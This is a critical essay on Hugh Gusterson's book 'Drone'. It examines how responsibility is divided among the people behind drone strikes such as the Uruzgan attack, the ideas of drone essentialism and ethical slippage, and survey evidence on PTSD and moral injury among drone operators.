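The people involved in a strike do not always know who is in charge. During the first American drone strike, on 7 October 2001, the CIA and the Air Force were jointly following the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. General Chuck Wald, who was in Saudi Arabia and believed he was in command, heard an unfamiliar voice on the radio clear the Predator to fire. The strike hit a vehicle outside a building and killed several bodyguards, but Omar escaped. Wald and his deputy asked each other who had done it (p. 13).

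Involving more people can also delay a strike. Martin's crew once followed a boat on the Tigris to a weapons cache, but the Army brigade responsible for the area would not approve a strike until its own officers had seen the video, and by then the men had gone (p. 37). The delay frustrated Martin, but defenders of drones praise this kind of checking.

One of those defenders was Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch. At a conference in February 2011, he argued that a fighter pilot short of fuel has to decide quickly from a glimpse, while a drone can circle for hours as several decision-makers study its video and consult lawyers (pp. 83–84). His argument rests on extra time and extra people, and the Americans had both in Uruzgan.

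Gusterson says that the participants confirmed one another's mistakes instead of questioning them (p. 70). This is true of the pilot and the camera operator but unfair to the screeners, who reported possible children. Their warning grew weaker as others relayed it. The crew described the children as adolescents, and the soldier on the ground treated the adolescents as possible fighters.

Malinowski could reply that Uruzgan was a poor test of his argument, because he imagined decision-makers who watch the video themselves. The ground commander could not see the convoy and knew only what the crew told him. That is a fair defense of the principle, but it also shows how much a decision depends on the people who relay what the video shows. Another observer helps only if he can reach the decision-maker without going through people who have already made up their minds.

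In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed a group of children. A drone operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that he was astonished, because in every strike he had worked on, "there are multiple eyes watching what we are doing".

### Causing a death, answering for it and feeling responsible

Gusterson does not offer a full theory of how blame is divided among the many people involved. His examples are easier to understand if we distinguish causing a death, being legally answerable for it and feeling responsible for it, because these often apply to different people.

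In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews fired the weapons and so caused the deaths most directly. But the ground commander had waited for hours before the attack, and he might have kept waiting if the Predator crew had passed on its doubts. McHale held that the crew had wasted the time the commander gave it. The military's summary criticizes the Predator crew, even though that crew never fired, and lists no failing by the helicopter crews. This seems reasonable if the helicopter crews had good grounds to trust what they heard. It implies that someone can bear much of the blame for a killing without firing a weapon.

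Legal responsibility depends on what the attackers knew and intended. The laws of war require them to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. On page 97, Gusterson applies these rules to Martin's Rocket Man strike. Martin and his superiors had chosen a legitimate target and taken care to protect the neighbors, so the death of the old man who walked into view "was not their fault".

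That verdict is persuasive for this case, but Gusterson moves from "lawful" to "blameless" without an argument. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the Uruzgan attack to challenge the assumption that civilian deaths are regrettable but acceptable whenever a strike complies with the law. Compliance also depends on how the military classifies people. Gusterson reports that officers low in the chain of command could approve a strike if they expected it to kill ten civilians or fewer, while a higher estimate required approval from further up. But he quotes reporting by *Der Spiegel* that the military counted drivers, bodyguards and male attendants as combatants whether or not they were (p. 97). A crew's story about who is in a car can therefore determine how many civilians the military officially expects a strike to kill, and who has to approve it.

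The feeling of responsibility does not follow the law or the chain of command. Bryant did not choose the men he helped to kill. "I guess collectively it was our action," he said, but he still held himself ultimately responsible because he had guided the missile in (p. 74). Having the last control over where the missile landed seems to have weighed more with him than who had chosen the target. His remark is good evidence of how he felt, but not of how much blame his superiors deserved.

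Even when many people share a decision, some of them can still influence it. In Afghanistan, American and British intelligence tracked Taliban members through their phones. If a suspect gave his name once during a call, the military treated his identity as confirmed for the next 24 hours. German analysts refused to pass on targeting information unless they could confirm who was holding the phone at that moment. Gusterson says this led to far fewer targeted killings in the areas they covered (p. 102). He does not show how many of the killings they prevented would have been mistakes, and there may have been less fighting in those areas anyway. Still, the German analysts kept a stricter standard than their allies without controlling the whole decision process.

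The case of Zabet Amanullah shows why their standard mattered. He was an Afghan politician who had refused to join the Taliban, but an American database linked his phone to a Taliban commander, Mohammed Amin. He called himself Amanullah on the phone, and Afghan media were covering his election campaign. The Americans tracking the phone decided that "Amanullah" was Amin's false name, and the military killed Amanullah from the air while he was campaigning (p. 101). The pattern is the same as in remote narrativization, though Gusterson does not call it that. The analysts assumed the phone was Amin's because of a database error that a sharper camera would not have corrected, and they made contrary evidence fit that assumption.

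### Drone essentialism and ethical slippage

Gusterson uses the term "drone essentialism" for the assumption that a drone's technical features determine what happens when people use it (p. 92). The same aircraft, with the same camera and missiles, may kill many civilians or few. Much depends on the crew's orders and training, pressure from commanders and what its unit regards as normal. This argument answers Malinowski, because a drone's ability to watch for hours does not ensure that its crew watches carefully. It also answers critics who think that killing by remote control must be careless.

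After investigating the Uruzgan attack for the Air Force, Major General James Poss warned that technology can give people a false sense that they see and know everything. Gusterson replies that the fault lay in how the crew filled the gaps left by an imperfect picture (p. 69).

His other term, "ethical slippage", describes how practice drifts from the official rules. American officials described strikes on known individuals whose files they had carefully reviewed. But in 2008 President George W. Bush approved "signature strikes" in Pakistan, which allowed the CIA to kill people it could not name if they behaved like insurgents. State Department officials complained that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp. Such a policy makes remote narrativization an official method, because it allows the CIA to kill people based on a story about what they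 are doing, without knowing who they are.

Reuters found in 2010 that of 500 people the CIA believed it had killed with drones over two years, only 14 were top-tier militants and 25 were mid- to high-level organizers (p. 94). The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* later reported, based on military documents, that during five months of one campaign in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people who died in airstrikes were not the intended targets.

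Gusterson attributes the weakening of targeting standards partly to politics inside the CIA. An internal report in 2004 raised the possibility that officers could be prosecuted for how they interrogated prisoners, which made killing suspects seem more attractive than detaining them. He also argues that strikes angered people and helped the enemy recruit, so the target lists grew, and officials who believed in drones then asked for looser rules. Permission to kill someone on a list expired after sixty days, and the journalist Jeremy Scahill claims that standards were more likely to weaken as the date approached.

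The drift could be reversed. Strikes in Pakistan fell sharply after 2010, and in 2013 the White House announced that it would require "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt.

"Slippage" is a slightly misleading word because it suggests that practice was once strict. In another early strike, the CIA killed three men collecting scrap metal because one of them was tall and might have been Osama bin Laden. A Pentagon spokeswoman said they were an appropriate target, although nobody yet knew exactly who they were (pp. 13–14). Looser rules do not explain the Uruzgan attack either, since it came eight months after McChrystal had tightened them to protect civilians. The problem there was how people worked under strict rules, which Gusterson's point about training and organizational culture explains better.

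Gusterson returned to these ideas in *Drone Warfare in Waziristan and the New Military Humanism* (2019). The Elliott School of International Affairs' *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019) describes its subject as the contradiction between drone essentialism and the slippage that observers have found. Both ideas concern the people who write the rules and run the units, as well as the crew. But neither includes a way to divide blame between a general who sets a policy and an operator who follows it.

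### Court review and the missing human

At the end of *Drone*, Gusterson imagines two futures. In the better one, which he considers less likely, an international treaty requires a human to take part in every decision to kill. It also requires states to keep all drone video and the discussions that led to each strike, so that an international court can review them if civilians die (p. 155).

Keeping a record of the discussions would be at least as important as keeping the video. The Uruzgan images were ambiguous, and the transcript showed how a warm spot came to be described as a rifle and children as teenagers. The public read the transcript only because a newspaper had asked for it. A court with both records could compare what the crew saw with what it told the ground commander. The court would still need the orders and target files to judge the people who set the rules.

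Having a person involved in the decision is a weaker safeguard. People took part in every stage of the Uruzgan attack, and the failure was in their judgment. A person can stop a bad strike only if they have the time, information and authority to refuse, as the German analysts did.

In his darker future, Gusterson imagines the CIA using tiny drones that recognize a face and kill by exploding or cutting an artery (pp. 152–153). At first a controller in Virginia must approve each match. The CIA director assures the president that the software rarely makes mistakes, a claim that journalists come to doubt years later. Then a man who bombed an American consulate escapes because the contractor who should have approved the match was distracted by a video game. The government responds by removing the human approver.

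This is another example of ethical slippage, in which a safeguard is removed because it once got in the way. After the change, no operator could say, as Bryant did, that he had guided the missile in. But people would still have supplied the photographs, decided how close a match had to be and chosen to do without human approval. An investigator asking why the drone had killed the wrong person would have to start with them.

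## Operator stress and moral injury

Nobody can shoot back at a drone crew in Nevada, yet the work leaves some crew members with lasting psychological damage. To say how many, one has to decide what to count. *The War You Never Leave* (2025), a feature on Military.com, describes operators' distress as moral injury and in the next sentence gives a percentage for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Writers on drones often run together four conditions that can occur separately:

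- Work stress comes from the conditions of the job, such as long hours, rotating shifts and too few staff. Over time it can turn into burnout, which leaves people exhausted and cynical about what they do.
- Clinical distress is a broader state of anger, sadness, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Air Force clinics measure it with a 45-item questionnaire, on which 63 points out of 180 count as high.
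- PTSD is a diagnosis. After an event involving death or serious injury, a person relives it in memories or nightmares, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge for more than a month.
- Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs, or from betrayal by those in authority. It is not a diagnosis.

### The figures in *Drone*

Gusterson takes his main figures (p. 79) from a 2011 Pentagon study of 840 drone operators. Between 46 and 48 percent had high levels of "operational stress", 17 percent were clinically distressed and 4 percent had PTSD. In his introduction, he promises to explain why operators "seem to have high rates" of PTSD (pp. 7–8). In chapter 3 he is more careful, and writes that the evidence is open to dispute, the studies are too few and the diagnosis is notoriously subjective. The chapter is the better guide,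 because 4 percent is well below the 10 to 18 percent that researchers have estimated for troops returning from deployment.

His endnote cites only two news reports for these figures. In one, an NPR story carried by WRVO (2011), officials said they had found a "handful" of pilots whose PTSD symptoms came directly from combat operations. Four percent of 840 is about 34 people. Both statements could be true if many of the 34 were not pilots or had symptoms from another cause, but Gusterson does not mention the difference.

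### What the surveys found

Much of the research comes from a group led by Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine. In 2010 his team handed paper questionnaires to 670 operators, 217 of them pilots. About 20 percent reported high distress, and 5 percent were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2 percent of airmen in noncombat jobs at the same installation. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues later repeated the survey online and received replies from 1,094 operators (*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, 2014). High distress had fallen to 10.72 percent, and 1.57 percent had high PTSD scores.

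A much better-known figure apparently comes from the same online survey. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, found that 47 of 1,084 operators, or 4.3 percent, met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The two papers use different scoring methods. Operators rated 17 symptoms from 1 to 5, and the lower figure is the share whose ratings added up to at least 50. The higher figure is the share who rated at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of arousal as moderate or worse. Someone could meet those criteria with a total of only 37. Neither method can establish a diagnosis, which requires a clinician.

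Both sides of the drone debate have misused the 4.3 percent PTSD figure for drone operators. Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* contradicts its own headline by giving a rate of 10 to 18 percent for returning troops. Eglin Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* points out that 4.3 percent is lower than the 8.7 percent of Americans who can expect to have PTSD in their lifetimes, but the survey asked only about the past month. Chappelle's paper also gives a fairer comparison, the roughly 3.5 percent of American adults who have PTSD in a given year. Drone operators therefore seem to have PTSD at roughly the same rate as other adults, which is slightly worrying in a group chosen for its stability. Colonel Kent McDonald, a co-author of the 2011 study, told NPR that the Air Force tries to recruit emotionally well-adjusted people.

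Figures from medical records are lower still. Christian Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* (2019) summarizes a 2013 comparison by Otto and Webber of diagnoses between 2003 and 2011. Drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Fewer than 1 percent of the drone operators had a diagnosis of PTSD.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) found that 6.15 percent of 715 operators met the symptom criteria. Everyone in that sample had witnessed at least one traumatic event through the video feed, so the figure does not show that PTSD had become more common.

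Little research has been done outside the United States. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, surveyed 41 Israeli operators and found that their average levels of depression and anxiety were well below the cutoffs for a diagnosis. Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, found potentially hazardous drinking in 41 percent of their British sample. According to Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (2023), that sample had 40 people. None had probable PTSD, but 30 percent had some symptoms.

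Xue, Sun and colleagues, who work at Chinese military hospitals, wrote the most recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026). They report that 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years. Norrholm and colleagues give the same percentage for operators who received any mental health diagnosis in their first two years, so the Chinese review may have mislabeled the figure.

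### What surveys and records miss

Medical records include only people who went to a doctor. Norrholm and colleagues note that service members often hide symptoms until they leave the military, because admitting to them can seem weak or might disqualify them from their work. Chappelle's online survey was anonymous, which should have helped, but only 49 percent of operators responded, and in the special operations command the figure was 27 percent. Those who didn't respond may have been too troubled, too busy, or not interested.

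Clinical interviews ought to be more reliable than questionnaires. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues used both in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, which Norrholm and colleagues list among the studies that put the PTSD rate at around 1 percent or lower. Interviewers can correct for a questionnaire that overstates symptoms, but they can't make reluctant airmen disclose theirs.

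Operators also have reason to expect little sympathy. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people, including drone crews, who affected combat without physical risk. It ranked above the Bronze Star, and many veterans were furious. The satirical website *Duffel Blog* invented a winner who also held Purple Hearts for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two months after the announcement, the new defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, canceled the medal (pp. 53–55).

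Critics of the medal assumed that bravery requires physical danger, but the military had not always applied this rule to pilots in the air. Drone crews spent 630 hours searching for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the al Qaeda leader in Iraq, and received a thank-you note. The F-16 pilot who killed him received the Distinguished Flying Cross, despite facing no real threat from the insurgents. People who scoff at the idea of PTSD in drone crews similarly assume that nobody can be traumatized without being in danger (p. 79). Some operators clearly share this assumption, though nobody has shown that the medal dispute itself kept operators from seeking help.

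Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, who spent six years investigating errors in drone missions. She had to watch the same accidents and unintended deaths over and over. After about three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later she had nightmares in which she was present at the events. A clinical interview confirmed that she had PTSD. "I just watched videos," she told them. "I can't have PTSD." But since 2013 the American diagnostic manual has accepted exposure through video if it happens at work. Xue and colleagues overlook this when they say that operators often fail to qualify for the diagnosis.

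Chappelle's online survey combined pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. The published list of background questions covers age, rank, shifts, sleep and earlier combat, but not whether the person had ever taken part in a strike. If PTSD were common among those who had killed and rare among the rest, the survey would still have produced a low overall figure.

### Shift work and the drive home

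The Air Force mainly blames operators' stress on long shifts and the abrupt change from killing on a screen to collecting children from soccer practice. The surveys support the explanation about long shifts. Operators named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their worst problems, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent more than two years at their station were more likely to have PTSD symptoms. But together these two factors explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who met the criteria for PTSD symptoms.

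Gusterson is more interested in the journey home (pp. 48–51). Armies have usually kept soldiers apart from their families during a war, which helps them stay disciplined and absorbed in the fighting, but drone crews go home every day. Martin drove to work in rush-hour traffic, fired missiles at people in another country and picked up a gallon of milk on the way back. When a policeman stopped him for speeding, he wondered how the man could not realize that Martin was at war. For a long time he could not tell his wife about the two boys and the old man. He was partly relieved when the Air Force sent him to Iraq.

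Another operator, who had also flown drones from a base in Afghanistan, told a reporter that it was easier to unwind there because he could compare experiences with the people around him. *Killing in High Definition* likewise notes that crews in the United States usually have nobody to talk to about combat after work. In the 2010 survey, operators listed the difficulty of combining family life with war among their main sources of stress. The commute is therefore a burden, but researchers would have to compare crews who do the same work in both places to show that it does more harm than living on a base abroad.

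Enemark thinks the drive home also has a moral effect. A soldier abroad lives for months among people who accept killing as part of the job, whereas a drone operator returns each evening to a place where killing is forbidden, and may find it harder each time to justify what he did that day. If Enemark is right, the commute contributes to moral injury and is not just a rival explanation for operators' distress.

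### Moral injury and Brandon Bryant

Gusterson finds the Air Force's explanation plausible but incomplete. He draws on the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who introduced the term "moral injury" in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), and the anthropologist Erin Finley, who studied Iraq war veterans. She found that PTSD depended less on how much violence veterans had seen than on how senseless it was, or how much they blamed themselves for the death of a comrade or civilian. Gusterson connects this finding to remote narrativization (pp. 80–81). A story in which a child dies for being in the wrong place, or in which the crew watches helplessly as insurgents kill American soldiers, can stay with an operator for years.

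His fullest example comes from Bryant, whose crew was following three men in Afghanistan with orders to hit the two at the back. The last man heard the missile and ran forward, and it struck all three. The last man lost a leg, and Bryant watched him bleed to death. In a later interview, Bryant grabbed his own leg as he described it (p. 74).

Bryant was eventually diagnosed with PTSD, but in 2013 he told an interviewer that "my deal is more moral injury". He said elsewhere that he had felt no fear but that the experience had been soul-crushing. Enemark makes the same distinction, writing that PTSD follows terror for one's own life, while moral injury comes from guilt and shame about harm done to others. Crews who are never in danger could therefore have little PTSD and a good deal of moral injury. Gusterson blurs this distinction by treating moral injury as a new way to understand PTSD.

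PTSD and moral injury can occur together. A Reaper sensor operator whom Norrholm and colleagues call Tom guided a missile into the home of a man his crew had watched for weeks. Someone ran out of the back, wounded, with a motionless toddler over his shoulders. Tom had nightmares and intrusive memories, and a clinical interview confirmed PTSD. He also felt intense guilt and avoided children's birthday parties.

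Definitions of moral injury differ on who has to do wrong. Shay calls it a "betrayal of what's right", and in his book about Vietnam the betrayer is often a commander. He later described a wound people suffer by violating their own ethics. In 2009, clinicians led by Brett Litz widened the definition to include failing to prevent a wrong, witnessing it or even learning about it, which would cover a screener who never touched the controls. Kent Drescher and colleagues concentrate on inhumane or cruel acts that cause suffering. The choice of definition affects any count of cases, because far more people in a drone unit have witnessed terrible acts than have committed them.

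Bryant's case fits Gusterson's theory less well than it first appears. By Gusterson's own account, the man who bled to death was an insurgent rather than an innocent victim. Bryant has also described a strike on five men who were carrying explosives. His crew waited until the men had made camp and gone to sleep, and then killed them. Bryant called it "cowardly murder". He did not dispute that the men were carrying explosives, but it troubled him that they had no chance to fight back.

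Enemark explains this better. He argues that soldiers traditionally earn permission to kill by accepting the risk that the enemy will kill them, a risk drone operators don't take. He thinks the problem is worst in targeted killings far from any battle. A crew that fires to protect soldiers under attack can at least tell itself that it saved someone. Remote intimacy makes targeted killings even harder to justify.

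Enemark concludes that if operators suffer moral injury, that harm is another reason for restraint. Governments like drones partly because they seem to expose none of their own people to harm, and moral injury would make that advantage smaller than it looks. The argument is sensible but weak by itself, because an air force that wanted only to prevent moral injury could recruit people who do not mind killing, which would protect the operators but nobody else.

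### How much moral injury explains

Most of the distress in the surveys probably has more ordinary causes. After reviewing about fifteen years of research, Norrholm and colleagues concluded that the worst problems for crews were shift work, poorly designed workstations and long, tedious surveillance, not combat. The newest American work, *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025), follows the same approach, testing whether worries about COVID-19 and pressures at work cause distress by leading to burnout.

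Moral injury is a more convincing explanation for operators' stress when researchers ask about deaths. In the 2019 survey, operators were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had seen more bystanders killed or felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This is close to what Gusterson, following Finley, would have predicted. But long hours also raised the odds of meeting the criteria, and an exhausted operator may find a death harder to live with.

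Bufford and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological and Spiritual Factors Affecting Well-Being Among Military Personnel*, found high distress in about a quarter of crew members. The strongest predictors were feeling overextended at work and a lack of meaning, which is distinct from both guilt and dissatisfaction with shift schedules. The distressed group had relatively many imagery analysts and pilots who fired weapons, and relatively few sensor operators, so Bryant's job was not the one most associated with distress, despite the responsibility he felt.

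Wayne Phelps, who wrote *On Killing Remotely* (2021), surveyed 254 airmen and found a similar difference between roles. Norrholm and colleagues report his figures for psychological trauma as 73 percent for those who had released weapons and 11 percent each for sensor operators and intelligence personnel. It is unclear whether these are rates within each group or shares of all those affected, so they cannot be reliably compared with the PTSD figures. Phelps also found that many people felt pride or satisfaction after a strike. He thinks reactions depend heavily on whether the target had shown his humanity during surveillance, for instance by playing with his children, or had planted bombs.

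On this evidence, moral injury accounts for a minority of troubled operators, but perhaps for many of the worst cases. No one can yet quantify this. The usual PTSD scales were not designed to measure guilt and shame, and Norrholm and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used them instead of a scale made for moral injury.

### Judging the strike for oneself

In *Avengers in Wrath*, Blair and House (2017) offer a way to protect crews. Dave Blair flew Predators, and Karen House counseled Predator and Reaper crews. They had expected that the better a crew knew a target, the more it would hurt to kill him, but with some targets they saw the opposite.

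Blair and House distinguish between two kinds of enemy. A "tragic" enemy fights for understandable reasons, and killing him becomes harder as the crew learns more about him. A "malicious" enemy, such as an Islamic State leader who has raped or beheaded captives, is hard to kill at first, because the crew sees only a human being. As the crew learns what he has done, killing him becomes easier to accept. They see the greatest danger of moral injury in between, when the crew can see that the target is a person but nobody has told them why he should die. They call this "Just Killing". They want commanders to explain each target, train crews in moral reasoning and give them time to decide whether they agree with the strike. They also want whole units to have periods away from combat, because some crews had killed so many people that they could not remember them all.

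Their argument rests on experience with crews, not on a survey, and one of their cases shows its limits. A pilot who was himself a parent waited for hours until a notorious terrorist facilitator had walked far enough from his child. The strike killed the man and spared the child, who came back and began to arrange the pieces of his father's body into a human shape. The pilot asked for another crew to replace him, even though he had every reason to think the strike was justified and it had gone as well as it could.

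The crew has to judge the target from information that mostly comes from the organization that wants him dead. The crew over Uruzgan was also sure it was watching the enemy. A clear conscience may protect an operator, but it is not evidence that the briefing was true, and he may suffer more if he later learns that it was false.

Phelps suggests almost the reverse, with different crews watching the target, carrying out the strike and assessing the damage. Nobody would then have to follow a man for weeks, kill him and count the pieces of his body. Norrholm and colleagues think a separate crew for the aftermath might require too many people. The 2019 survey gives another reason for caution, because operators who felt only shared responsibility for a bystander's death were still more likely to have PTSD symptoms.
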